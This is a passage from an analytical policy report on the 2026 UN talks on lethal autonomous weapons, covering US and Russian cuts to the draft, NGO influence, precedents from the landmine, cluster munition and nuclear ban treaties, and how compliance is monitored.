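| Rolling text, November 2024 | "Context-appropriate human control and judgement" | Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability |
| Rolling text, December 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | None of these words |
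| Draft report, July 2026 | Human judgement and control | All four words again |
| Final report, September 2026 | "Control and human judgment" | None of the four words, but people must be able to understand the anticipated effects |

Observers asked for the language that was restored between December and July, and they may have helped bring it back. Acheson reported that at the chair's consultation in January 2026, some participants pointed out that earlier agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. It was back six months later, and the ICRC listed it among the provisions it said states had to keep.

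The chair circulated a revised draft on the morning of Thursday 3 September, with a day and a half left. In the UN transcript of that day's session, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal* (2026), the chair explains the changes paragraph by paragraph. The chair had added clarifications to save one paragraph because some delegations did not accept that its terms were agreed in IHL. The chair had also deleted a paragraph under which states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have.

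Austria and Brazil regretted that deletion but could accept the draft. Switzerland called the text a "minimum substantive basis" and warned that further deletions could jeopardize the whole package. Brazil said further dilution would be "untenable". The chair then moved the four central paragraphs, including those on human control, to informal talks that evening.

The United States and Russia still proposed late changes and deletions that would dilute the draft, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026). The United States had also formally asked at least six governments, through diplomatic channels, to support its position on the draft. One diplomat took this as a sign that Washington was trying to reach consensus.

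The fullest account of the last day of the talks comes from the *Washington Post*, which relied on three people with knowledge of the talks and on documents it had seen. Tan (2026) summarised the report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. The UN's cameras were off and the civil society observers had left. The United States and Russia each had about ten lawyers working on the text, almost twice the number of diplomats in other delegations, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the pace of the changes. The two countries removed the requirements that systems operate predictably and reliably, the reference to ethical considerations, and a requirement that a human review AI-identified targets before a strike.

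Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also names Russia and the United States and lists further cuts. The text lost its references to design and development, traceability and explainability, and its scope narrowed from international law as a whole to IHL. The chair later described the scope slightly differently, as "international law applicable in armed conflict". The final report kept a definition of the weapons, the principle that legal compliance requires human control and judgement, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply.

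Delegates had stopped the clock on Friday evening, a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline, so the report is dated 4 September although they finished in the early hours of the 5th. Nobody blocked the report, not even the governments that had called further cuts untenable. Those governments had little choice if they wanted a text to take to the November conference. Austria told the preparatory meeting the following week that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes "at last minute".

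According to the same *Washington Post* report, the 2023 version of the Pentagon's own directive contains several provisions like those cut in Geneva. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a revision within 90 days, but the government had not published one by late September. American negotiators may not have wanted to endorse abroad rules the Pentagon was about to rewrite, though no one has confirmed this motive.

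### From 42 states to 76

Support for negotiating on this text grew quickly in the year before those cuts. In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement for 42 countries, which said they were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations" on the basis of the rolling text. Automated Decision Research followed the number from there:

- By the end of 2025, 46 states had taken this position in the statement or in a working paper based on it.
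- At the March 2026 session, 26 more joined them, helped by a statement from the African Group that spoke for all its CCW members.
- In the final session, another four signed an updated joint statement, which made 76. Seventy of these states were parties to the CCW.

In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly also called on the CCW parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

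These statements commit a government to little. A state that joins one accepts the text as a starting point and can still oppose any clause in it. Joining does not commit the state to signing a treaty or even mean that it wants one, since some of the 76 had not explicitly supported a legally binding instrument. A group statement also reveals less about each member than a speech by its own government.

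The 76 states endorsed versions that were under discussion between May 2025 and 31 August 2026. When they did so, none of them had seen the report that the GGE adopted on the last night. Campaigners applied the same figure to the new text, which is reasonable for states that mainly wanted talks to begin, but less so for any that cared about a clause that had been removed.

The number of states that support a treaty is also a poor guide to who shapes its wording. Automated Decision Research counted speeches at the March session and found that Russia made the most, followed by Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil. Of the 26 most active countries, 13 supported a legal instrument, 8 did not and 5 had not declared a position. Some opponents of a treaty were therefore as active in discussing the text as many of its supporters.

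### Showing that an NGO changed the text

Similar wording is weak evidence that campaigners influenced a treaty text, because both may have drawn on the same source. NGOs, the ICRC and the rolling text all define an autonomous weapon in much the same terms, but *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, an article published by the US Air Force's Air University, traces the most common version of the definition to the Pentagon's 2012 directive.

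A Pentagon phrase may also have entered the 2026 report. On 4 September the chair explained that the definition distinguishes a class of targets, from which the weapon chooses, from a "specific group of targets" that personnel have determined, such as a particular formation. Attacking such a specific group apparently does not make a weapon autonomous. The Pentagon directive uses "specific target groups" in almost the same way to distinguish semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones.

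Dated drafts give better evidence of influence, and the GGE produced many. UNODA lists two rolling texts from the final stage, two draft reports, two sets of suggestions from the chair and the final version. Of the five numbered working papers of 2026, one came from the ICRC and one from a private group, the Human Flag Association. An NGO's claim to influence is at least plausible if it requested a specific change and the next draft contains it, as happened with three changes.

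The clearest example is the addition of the word "functionally" to the definition of an autonomous weapon. In its comments on the November 2024 text, Article 36 warned that "an integrated combination" of weapon and technology might suggest that every function had to sit in one physical unit. A drone that receives its targets from a separate computer could then fall outside the definition. The December 2025 text used "functionally integrated combination" instead. The chair pointed out this change, among others, to observers in January, and the word remains in a later version of the definition quoted by Sari (2026).

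Article 36 also complained that the text did not clearly require users to understand a system and its likely effects. The December 2025 draft asked states to ensure, through testing and training, that people understood the weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects. On 3 September 2026 the chair softened this to require only that the effects be understandable, on the grounds that nobody can guarantee understanding. The softer wording was still in the text after the last night of negotiations.

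The third change concerns weapon reviews, which are states' legal checks on new weapons. The December draft used "should" for these reviews. In January some observers objected that this turned an obligation into a recommendation, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) repeated the point to delegates on 4 March, citing Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. By 4 September Türkiye was listing the paragraph on reviews among those that used "must". Türkiye, which has not joined the protocol, added that each state would conduct reviews only according to its own obligations.

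None of this proves that civil society proposals caused the changes. A government may have asked for the same changes in a closed meeting or in its own paper, and lawyers who read a draft carefully will often notice the same flaw. Two of the three changes also required the major military powers to give up very little.

Testimony from negotiators is limited evidence of who shaped the text. When presenting the report to the preparatory meeting, the chair, In den Bosch, called the rolling text a synthesis of states' proposals and positions, but also credited "textual suggestions" from observers (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*). Chairs routinely thank all contributors on such occasions, and In den Bosch did not attribute any clause to a particular one. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) gives more direct evidence of the ICRC's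 involvement. It reports that on the last day of the September 2025 session, delegations discussed new wording that the ICRC had written.

Some civil society proposals failed. The ICRC, Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch and Article 36 pressed for specific rules on weapons that target people, and the first three wanted a ban, but in August 2026 the draft still had no such rules. On 4 March, Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) urged states to retain every element that helped ensure meaningful human control, but states removed several in September. NGOs seem to have done best where they improved the drafting of something that most governments already wanted.

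A request can be met as a side effect of another change. In January, observers objected to the exception that let states keep prohibited weapons for training and countermeasures. The exception was gone by September because the chair had deleted the whole paragraph, including the commitment not to manufacture, stockpile or transfer such weapons. A researcher who only counted granted requests would wrongly record this as a success for the NGOs.

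The evidence for American and Russian influence on the text is stronger than any NGO can offer for its own. Armenia welcomed the safeguards on reliability in the draft of 3 September, but the final report dropped the word, and people with knowledge of the talks told the *Washington Post* that the United States and Russia were responsible.

For *NGO Influence in International Organizations* (2018), Tallberg, Dellmuth, Agné and Duit surveyed more than 400 NGOs involved in five other international organisations and interviewed officials. They argue that NGOs gain influence by giving officials useful information in exchange for access. That matches the record in Geneva, where precise legal drafting got further than moral appeals. But the NGOs surveyed have an interest in believing that they matter, and a survey cannot show what governments would have decided without them.

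The GGE comparison does not show that the observers' presence protected the text's safeguards. The text lost them after the observers had left, but the deadline was then hours away, and the hardest bargaining is usually private anyway. Better data on governments' positions may come from a standard questionnaire that ACGO, a research team at the University of Halle, gave delegations at the March session (ACGO, *Geneva*, 2026).

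### Whether the campaign narrowed the debate

Some critics think NGOs sent the discussion in the wrong direction. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) accepts that autonomous weapons raise legitimate legal and ethical worries but criticizes "phantom concerns rooted in misunderstandings about technology and military operations". It argues that the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants limits when and where forces may use these weapons, but cannot justify a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. This is a good argument against the early calls to prohibit all fully autonomous weapons, but a weaker one against the rolling text, which mostly deals with when and how forces may use such weapons.

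Another complaint is that the campaign reduced a complicated policy question to a single demand. Blanchard and Goussac found that the public debate can give the false impression that the only choice is whether to negotiate a treaty. They do not blame NGOs for this, but Stop Killer Robots encouraged that impression in its August briefing, under the heading "Nothing less than negotiations as the next step". A state that might have accepted detailed rules on testing, for example, had reason to fear that any concession would count as a step towards a treaty. Türkiye said that the group's work should not become one.

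The same pressure may have hardened the opposition. A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the American position had stiffened over the six months before September, around the time support for negotiations passed 70 states. But Washington was also revising its policy on autonomous weapons during those months, which may also explain the change. Russia was already objecting to new rules before support surged.

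The forum probably did more than the campaign to make the debate narrow. The CCW's remit keeps discussion close to IHL. Minor points out that the GGE made most of its progress on human control and much less on human rights and the ethics of targeting people, the subjects NGOs kept trying to add.

A more awkward criticism is that campaigners kept supporting the text as it was weakened. On 1 September Human Rights Watch told delegates to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form, because "anything less" would undo years of progress. Within a week of the cuts, it called the weaker text "a sufficient foundation for launching negotiations". This was reasonable, because a treaty conference could restore what the GGE had removed, and rejecting the report would have left the majority with nothing to take to November. But opponents could see that campaigners would still support the text after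 each round of deletions. In November, when the majority started cutting language to keep Russia and the United States on board, the text it was defending had already lost most of what those two countries disliked.

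## Treaties negotiated by willing states and NGOs outside the consensus rule

States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons can negotiate one outside the CCW, though it would bind only those that join. Frustrated majorities have already done this for three other weapons. A small core group of states ran its own conferences on landmines and later on cluster munitions, which scatter bomblets over a wide area. The UN General Assembly convened the negotiations on nuclear weapons. All three efforts produced bans, but China, Russia and the United States have not joined any of them.

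### Stand-alone conferences on landmines and cluster munitions

In the mid-1990s, UNICEF, the UN refugee agency, the ICRC and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition of NGOs, wanted a total ban on antipersonnel mines, but the CCW's parties could agree only on a stricter version of their existing protocol. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), which Bonnie Docherty wrote with Harvard law students, describes how supporters of a ban then pursued one outside the convention.

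In October 1996, 75 states met in Ottawa. To take part, a government had to endorse a draft declaration calling for urgent negotiations on a ban on anti-personnel mines. As the meeting closed, Canadian foreign minister Lloyd Axworthy challenged the delegates to return at the end of 1997 to sign a treaty, although they had not yet agreed on a text.

Governments had chances to change the draft at four conferences in the first half of 1997, in Vienna, Bonn, Johannesburg and Brussels. Those that wanted to participate fully in the final round had to sign a declaration committing them to finish within the year, while others could attend as observers. About 120 states then negotiated in Oslo from 1 to 18 September, under a rule that substantive changes needed a two-thirds majority. They adopted the treaty without using that rule, and more than 120 states signed it in Ottawa in December.

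The ICRC and the ICBL were formally observers in Oslo, but they had much more influence than that suggests. One American negotiator complained of a "free for all" in which NGOs had "virtually equal status inside the delegations". The ICBL successfully lobbied for help for mine victims. It also helped defeat American proposals for a geographic exception, looser definitions and reservations that would have delayed the treaty's entry into force. The United States, which never signed the treaty, needed the support of two-thirds of the conference to add its exceptions, whereas the CCW's consensus rule would have let it hold up the whole text until it got them.

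The process for cluster munitions was similar. In November 2006, a few months after Israel had used them heavily in Lebanon, the CCW's Third Review Conference failed to agree on opening negotiations. On the last day, Norway announced that it would start its own. In February 2007, 46 states met in Oslo and endorsed the goal of a treaty by the end of 2008. More than 100 took part in discussing the draft in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, and 107 adopted the final text by acclamation in Dublin on 30 May 2008. Again, only states that had endorsed a declaration could negotiate in the last round. The president in Dublin could have put the entire treaty to a vote but did not need to.

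Norway and six partners (Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru) controlled the draft. They revised it after each conference and avoided the square brackets of UN drafting, so an opponent could not keep a weaker alternative in the text just by proposing it. In November 2026, weaker alternatives stayed in every operative part of the CCW mandate that way.

NGOs in the Cluster Munition Coalition spoke in plenaries and working groups, handed out legal analyses and lobbied behind the scenes, often together with people injured by the weapons. The NGOs could not formally propose wording in the final negotiations or adopt the treaty. The ICRC circulated its own analyses and recommended amendments. The right to speak was safer than in the CCW because procedural questions needed only a simple majority, so one delegation could not hold up the conference over who could speak.

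### A General Assembly mandate for the nuclear ban

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) arose because many governments had lost patience with another consensus forum, the review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty obliges its parties to pursue nuclear disarmament, but the conferences had achieved little. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted three conferences in 2013 and 2014 on how nuclear detonations affect people and the environment. By the end of the third, 127 states had backed a pledge to work for a prohibition.

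The 2015 review conference ended without a final declaration, and supporters took the matter to the General Assembly. There, 138 states voted to set up a working group on legal measures. The group recommended a treaty, and in 2016, 123 states voted to convene a conference to negotiate one.

That conference met in New York for a week in March 2017 and for three weeks in June and July. The nuclear-armed states refused to come, so most of the delegations present already agreed on the treaty's general purpose. They adopted it by 122 votes to one, with Singapore abstaining. The Netherlands cast the only vote against, which would have blocked the treaty under a consensus rule.

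Civil society had less access than in Oslo or Dublin. NGOs and the ICRC attended plenary sessions and held side events, but states finished the text in meetings closed to them. Human Rights Watch calls this "a concerning downside" of any General Assembly process that follows the same model.

| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convened by | Canada and a core group | Norway and a core group | UN General Assembly |
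| From launch to adoption | About 11 months | 15 months | About 7 months |
| Rule for substance | Two-thirds | Two-thirds | Two-thirds |
| Vote on the final text | None | None | 122 to 1 |
| NGOs and the ICRC | Observers, close to delegations | Could speak, no formal proposals | Plenaries only |
| Parties in autumn 2022 | 164 | 110 | 68 |

The seven months counted for the nuclear ban exclude the earlier conferences and the working group, so the General Assembly is not obviously the faster route. Support also fell as the commitment became more serious. Of the 122 states that voted for the nuclear treaty, only a little over half had joined five years later, and only 74 states in total had joined by September 2025.

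Human Rights Watch gives majority voting much of the credit for all three treaties, because delegates who know they can lose a vote have a reason to compromise. This is plausible but hard to show, since two of the three conferences never voted. The declarations that states had to sign before the final round probably mattered at least as much. A government that disliked a ban had to commit to one or attend as an observer, so it could not spend the last weeks arguing over whether to have a treaty.

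### The 2022 proposal for autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic proposed in 2022 that states negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the consensus rule, either in a stand-alone process or through the UN General Assembly. Participants would commit at the outset to creating new law. They would decide procedure and substance by majority vote, set an ambitious deadline, and let a wide range of states, UN agencies and NGOs take part. The treaty would have the two-tier structure that Human Rights Watch had already recommended.

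The proposal answers several objections from governments. Some CCW parties had said privately that leaving would look like bad faith, since they had spent years asking the convention to act. Human Rights Watch replied that states could pursue both tracks at once. It also noted that the 2019 guiding principles describe the CCW as "an appropriate framework" for the issue, which leaves room for others.

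The two stand-alone treaties, on landmines and cluster munitions, are good evidence against other governments' worry that a treaty from outside the UN would lack authority. The UN secretary-general is the depositary for both, receives the parties' reports and convenes their meetings. Both also have about as many parties as the CCW or more. In autumn 2022, the landmine treaty had 164 parties and the cluster munitions treaty had 110, while the CCW had 126 and its individual protocols had between 96 and 119.

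The reply on military powers is weaker. Human Rights Watch notes that more than half of the countries with cluster munition stockpiles, and two-thirds of the producers and users, took part in the Oslo Process. It adds that a strong treaty can still influence developers of autonomous weapons even if they stay away. The Oslo turnout shows only that some producers may take part. The claim about influence depends on how earlier treaties affected countries that never joined, and that record is mixed.

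The proposal's requirements of a common purpose and wide participation are also somewhat in tension. A one-line commitment to ban landmines was enough for everyone to know what they were agreeing to. A declaration on autonomous weapons would have to specify which systems to prohibit and how much human control to require over the rest. If it were vague, states could sign it and then reopen the whole argument during negotiations, but a precise declaration would exclude many of the governments that have voted for negotiations.

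The CCW has so far not produced a treaty, as Human Rights Watch expected. Human Rights Watch also thought further meetings there would achieve little, but the expert group has since produced several detailed drafts. A conference outside the CCW would now have a text to start from, unlike in 2022.

### General Assembly resolutions and consultations, 2023 to 2026

The General Assembly has moved toward the 2022 proposal without adopting it. Its First Committee, where every member state can vote, has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons each autumn since 2023.

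| Year | What the resolution did | Committee vote (for, against, abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Asked the secretary-general to collect views and report | 164, 5, 8 |
| 2024 | Set up informal consultations in New York | 161, 3, 13 |
| 2025 | Urged the CCW to finish its elements with future negotiations in view | 156, 5, 8 |
| 2026 | Called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" | 163, 5, 9 |

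Ninety-six states attended the consultations on 12 and 13 May 2025. All UN members could attend, and the agenda went beyond the law of armed conflict. The meeting showed that the General Assembly can host a broader discussion than the one in Geneva. Delegates exchanged views but did not negotiate a text, so the meeting did not test whether states could draft rules together there.

Løvold reported the 2026 figures, which are from the committee's vote on draft resolution L.37 on 29 October. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the same number in favour. The full Assembly votes again on each committee text, usually in December, and the totals can change. In 2025, support rose from 156 votes in committee to 164 in the Assembly.

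Support has stayed at roughly 160 states while the resolutions' wording has become more demanding. The opposition has changed more than the vote totals show. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but against those of 2025 and 2026.

Every one of these resolutions left the CCW in charge of any negotiations. A General Assembly process would need a resolution that convened a conference and set its dates, as the 2016 resolution did for nuclear weapons. If the Assembly treated that as an important question, the resolution would need the support of two-thirds of the states voting yes or no. In October 2026, 168 states voted yes or no, so the threshold would have been 112, which would still have been met if 51 of the 163 supporters had voted no.

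But it is much easier for a government to vote to ask the CCW to negotiate than to vote to move the subject out of the CCW. Western states that insist on the CCW as the forum might well refuse to move it. In the nuclear case, 15 fewer states voted for negotiations than had voted for the working group a year earlier. A similar loss here would not change the result of the vote, but it might matter a great deal for the treaty if the missing states were those with advanced arms industries.

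### Calls for a parallel process after November 2026

So far, mainly NGOs have pressed states to leave the CCW. On the day the Review Conference ended, the Future of Life Institute, an NGO that works on the risks of AI, published a statement by its chair, Max Tegmark, in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026). He urged frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard", which seems to mean the General Assembly, though the statement does not name it. Løvold also concluded that states serious about protecting people would have to pursue rules elsewhere.

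Before the conference opened, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross had asked for preparations for a parallel process. After the conference, the ICRC (2026) renewed its call for legally binding rules. This call for a treaty should not count as support for leaving the CCW. The ICRC needs to stay on working terms with governments that oppose a treaty as well as those that want one.

No government appears to have announced a conference of its own by early December. Norway was quicker in 2006, when it launched the cluster munitions process before delegates had left Geneva. But Canada hosted its first landmine meeting five months after the CCW talks ended, so two weeks without an announcement is weak evidence that none will come.

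A core group would likely include Austria, Ireland and Mexico, which helped to lead all three earlier processes and were among the seven states that proposed one-year talks on autonomous weapons in October 2026. Of the other four, Belgium had worked on the landmine treaty, New Zealand on cluster munitions and Brazil on the nuclear ban, while Panama had no such role.

These governments already have partners outside the CCW. The Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that six governments sponsored a forum in New York in September 2026 with the institute, the ICRC, the UN human rights office and The Elders, a group of former leaders. But the speakers asked for negotiations within the CCW, and some of the sponsors may not want to pursue the issue outside it.

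The new CCW mandate also gives cautious governments a reason to wait until the expert group reports in 2028. A core group could use those two years to prepare, for instance by agreeing on what a declaration should say. But states without large disarmament teams may not be able to staff two sets of talks, so the group could make little progress in that time.

### What the earlier treaties changed

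The landmine treaty's clearest result is the destruction of weapons. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines, and gives parties four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land. By 2022 they had destroyed more than 55 million mines and cleared hundreds of square kilometres, according to Human Rights Watch. Some of those mines were surely obsolete, but an army that has destroyed its mines cannot lay them in a later war, even if its government has turned against the treaty.

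More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines, and about a dozen still did, or kept the right to, in the mid-2020s. Open trade in mines between governments almost disappeared after the mid-1990s, but the United States supplied them to Ukraine in late 2024.

Recorded casualties fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine a day in 2013, then rose to 17 a day in 2024, according to *Landmine Monitor*, an annual survey by NGO researchers. The 2024 total was 6,279 deaths and injuries, with the most in Myanmar and Syria. These figures include casualties from other unexploded ordnance and from improvised mines used by armed groups, and they rise and fall with wars. They are poor evidence for or against the treaty unless one also knows who laid the mines. Russia and Myanmar, which have both used mines extensively in recent years, are not parties.

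The Convention on Cluster Munitions has a stronger record among its members. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2022 that there had been no reports of any party using cluster munitions since the treaty's adoption, and that parties had destroyed 99 per cent of their declared stocks, or nearly 1.5 million munitions containing 178 million bomblets. Peru destroyed the last of the declared stocks in December 2023.

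States outside the treaty still use cluster munitions. Russia and Ukraine have both fired them since 2022, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in July 2023. Researchers counted 1,172 casualties worldwide in 2022, most of them in Ukraine. Some of this confirms the treaty's value to its members, whose territory and armies it has largely freed of the weapon. But fifteen years of stigma did not stop non-parties from using cluster munitions once they were fighting a large artillery war.

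The nuclear ban has the fewest demonstrated results. No nuclear-armed state has joined, and there is no sign that any has cut its arsenal because of the treaty. Supporters say it has strengthened norms against nuclear weapons and begun to set standards for helping victims of nuclear tests. The claim about helping victims is easier to check because it concerns the parties' own actions.

### The withdrawals

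In 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and they argued that the threat from Russia had changed what they needed for their defence. The withdrawals took effect between late December 2025 and February 2026. They reduced the number of parties from 166, including two that had joined since 2022, to 161.

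Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025. It was the first state to do so, though it had never held any of the weapons. The other four had never joined that treaty.

Ukraine cannot leave the landmine treaty while it is at war. A withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, but a state that is at war at that point remains bound until the war ends. In July 2025, Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation instead. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and several other parties objected.

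Five of the 166 parties to the mine ban treaty withdrew, while Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed. Finland, one of the five, had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012, and in 2025 it was planning to produce them again. The five were among the members for which giving up mines had come to carry a military risk. Most of the remaining parties face no prospect of a land invasion and give up little by not having mines. The withdrawals are therefore better evidence of whether states will keep to the treaty when they feel threatened than the total number of members is.

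A treaty on autonomous weapons would face this pressure from the start. Those five countries are investing in drones for the same reason they want mines, and jamming on the Ukrainian front has given armies a strong motive to build drones that can finish an attack without a radio link. Negotiators could include longer notice periods or a wartime clause like the one that binds Ukraine. These can delay a departure but may also discourage states from joining.

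### Whether the model fits autonomous weapons

In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists who favour regulation, warned against copying the earlier campaigns. Landmines are objects that people can photograph, count and destroy, whereas autonomy is a function that many different weapons can have, and two weapons that look the same may differ in whether they have it. A drone that needs a pilot's approval for each strike may be able to attack on its own after a change of software. Counting destroyed stockpiles would therefore not measure a treaty's success.

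The older treaties also regulate functions, more than this comparison implies, though the difference is real. The landmine treaty covers mines that explode through "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". A Claymore mine, which fires steel balls in one direction, is legal if a soldier sets it off by remote control and illegal if a tripwire does, so the treaty bans one way of using the same hardware. The ICRC has proposed very similar wording for autonomous weapons that target people.

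The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition can detect and engage a single target and meets several other technical conditions. Its drafters thus exempted some munitions because they find their own targets. The exemption shows that a conference can agree on detailed technical distinctions and that precise sensors can count in a weapon's favour, as the United States argues about autonomy today.

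The precedents do not solve detection. Someone who finds a mine can see its tripwire, but a drone's software setting may leave no trace after the drone has exploded.

Evidence of harm is also much less clear for autonomous weapons than it was for landmines. When governments met in Ottawa, surgeons and deminers had years of evidence from Afghanistan, Angola and Cambodia. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), the UN attributes 80 per cent of this year's civilian deaths in Sudan to drones, but NPR calls the drones in these wars semi-autonomous and says that humans remain in control for now. Tegmark's statement, however, says that "Slaughterbots are killing innocent civilians". Most of the deaths that campaigners can count come from weapons that a person steers, so a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not have prevented them.

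Supporters can reply that waiting for casualties would defeat the purpose of a treaty. The CCW banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had fielded them widely. This is a fair precedent for acting early, although the ban came from a consensus forum and covered a weapon that few armies considered essential. Public opinion may also make up for some of the missing evidence. Løvold cites a survey for the Future of Life Institute in which 94 per cent of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons, with similarly strong support in France and Germany. But the institute campaigns for such a treaty, and support expressed in a survey is much weaker than the public pressure that survivors helped to create in the 1990s.

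The hardest objection to a treaty negotiated in a breakaway process is that the United States, Russia, Israel and China would almost certainly stay out of it, as they did with the earlier ones. None of them voted for even a request for negotiations. Supporters answer that stigma and supply chains also constrain countries that don't join, and some cases support this. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016, citing the political climate and falling orders. ST Engineering in Singapore, another country outside the cluster munitions treaty, announced a similar decision in 2015. Many banks and pension funds will not invest in companies that make cluster munitions.

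This mechanism would probably be weaker for autonomous weapons. Cluster munitions have no civilian use, so investors and parliaments know what to avoid, but autonomous drones rely on cameras, processors and software that also go into cars and phones. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that some autonomous weapons are "easy to purchase or even to create", including for criminal groups. Hehir meant this as a reason to act quickly, which it is, but it also means that outsiders would still have plenty of other suppliers if the treaty's parties banned transfers.

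The comparison with mines is even less favourable on military value. By the 1990s many officers doubted that antipersonnel mines were worth using, which made it easier for governments to give them up. Few officers now express that doubt about autonomy. The two-tier approach makes joining easier, because a state could keep autonomous weapons for use against missiles, radars and warships and give up those that target people. Countries with modern navies would be unlikely to accept a total ban, since their ships already depend on automatic defences.

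Rosert and Sauer advised concentrating on an obligation to keep human control over the use of force instead of trying to ban a category of weapon. The expert group's drafts had already moved toward such an obligation, and a conference of willing states could restore by a two-thirds vote what the drafts lost in September 2026. The conference's treaty would govern how the parties' own forces use these weapons, and perhaps what they buy, even if Russia and the United States ignored it.

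## Checking compliance once a treaty exists

Each party to the landmine treaty reports on itself every year, and a group of NGOs compares the reports with other evidence. The chemical weapons treaty goes further and has its own inspectors. These checks work best on things that people can count or sample, such as mines in a depot or traces of nerve agent in soil. They would work less well on autonomous weapons, because the best evidence of whether a person or a program chose a target is usually in the attacking army's records.

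### Annual reports under the landmine treaty

A state that joins the landmine treaty must send the UN secretary-general its first Article 7 report within 180 days, then report by 30 April each year. Each report lists the mines the state has stockpiled, destroyed or kept for training, and the areas still mined. An Implementation Support Unit in Geneva helps governments with the forms and prepares their meetings, but it has no power to inspect.

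The parties to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention judge progress mostly from states' reports about themselves. A document for their December 2025 meeting makes these reports the "main source of data" for assessing the treaty's five-year action plan (UNODA, 2025). The treaty's Committee on Cooperative Compliance, which deals with suspected violations, also drew on what states had reported about themselves in its 2025 observations (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, 2025).

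Self-reporting can still expose a breach. Greece should have destroyed its landmine stockpile by March 2008. According to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), it had 261,347 mines left at the end of 2024, down from nearly 1.57 million. Ukraine missed its deadline in 2010 and has reported the same 3,364,433 mines since 2020. Both governments published the figures that show they are in violation. The other parties have mostly responded by asking for explanations, and in June 2025 Greece explained that its Croatian contractor had paused the work to improve its facilities. The yearly questions may have helped keep Greece destroying its mines, but the work has been slow.

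A government that stops reporting gets even less attention. Tuvalu has owed its first report since August 2012. Djibouti's latest figure for the mines it keeps for training dates from 2004, and Kenya's from 2007. In November 2024 the parties agreed that the treaty's president will "assist and engage with" any state that gives no information on such mines for two years running.

### Thailand's complaint against Cambodia

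Under Article 8 of the landmine treaty, a state that accuses another of a violation sends it a request for clarification through the UN secretary-general, and the accused state has 28 days to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the accuser can take the matter to a meeting of the parties. The meeting can send up to nine experts to investigate, by majority vote if necessary, and they can stay in the country for up to 14 days. The meeting can then ask the state to correct any violation, but it cannot impose a penalty.

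Thailand started this procedure on 24 July 2025, after two mine incidents that month on what it regards as its side of the border with Cambodia. Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs accused Cambodia of breaking the treaty's central ban. A week later, the secretary-general offered to pass on the request and invited Thailand to send more material, according to a letter from the Permanent Mission of Thailand to the United Nations (2025). At the parties' meeting that December, Thailand (2025) said that nobody had used Article 8 before and asked for an independent fact-finding mission. In a statement published by the ministry, Thailand asked what would happen after the next casualty if a party could plant new mines and "simply deny it without consequence".

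Cambodia maintains that it has laid no new mines. In February 2026, its mine action authority argued that decades of war had left the border contaminated (AKP's *Cambodia Reaffirms Ottawa Convention Commitments Amid Reports of Anti-Personnel Mines Along Border* (2026)). The two governments therefore disagree about whether mines in the same stretch of ground are new or old. On 3 December 2026, more than sixteen months after Thailand's request, Cambodia was still rejecting the charge at the parties' next annual meeting (CEN's *កម្ពុជា បដិសេធការចោទប្រកាន់ដដែលៗរបស់ថៃ* (2026)).

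This case was technically fairly easy for investigators. An unexploded mine stays where someone put it, and experts can examine its type, its condition and the soil around it. The obstacle was getting both governments to accept an outside examination. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have the same obstacle and much poorer physical evidence.

### The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) set up its own monitoring project in June 1998, six months after governments signed the treaty banning landmines. The project, now called the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, also covers cluster munitions. The merged coalition, ICBL-CMC, describes the Monitor as the "de facto monitoring regime" for the landmine and cluster munition treaties, but stresses that it is not a formal inspection regime. The Monitor's researchers cannot demand entry to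 a depot, and it does not send them into war zones.

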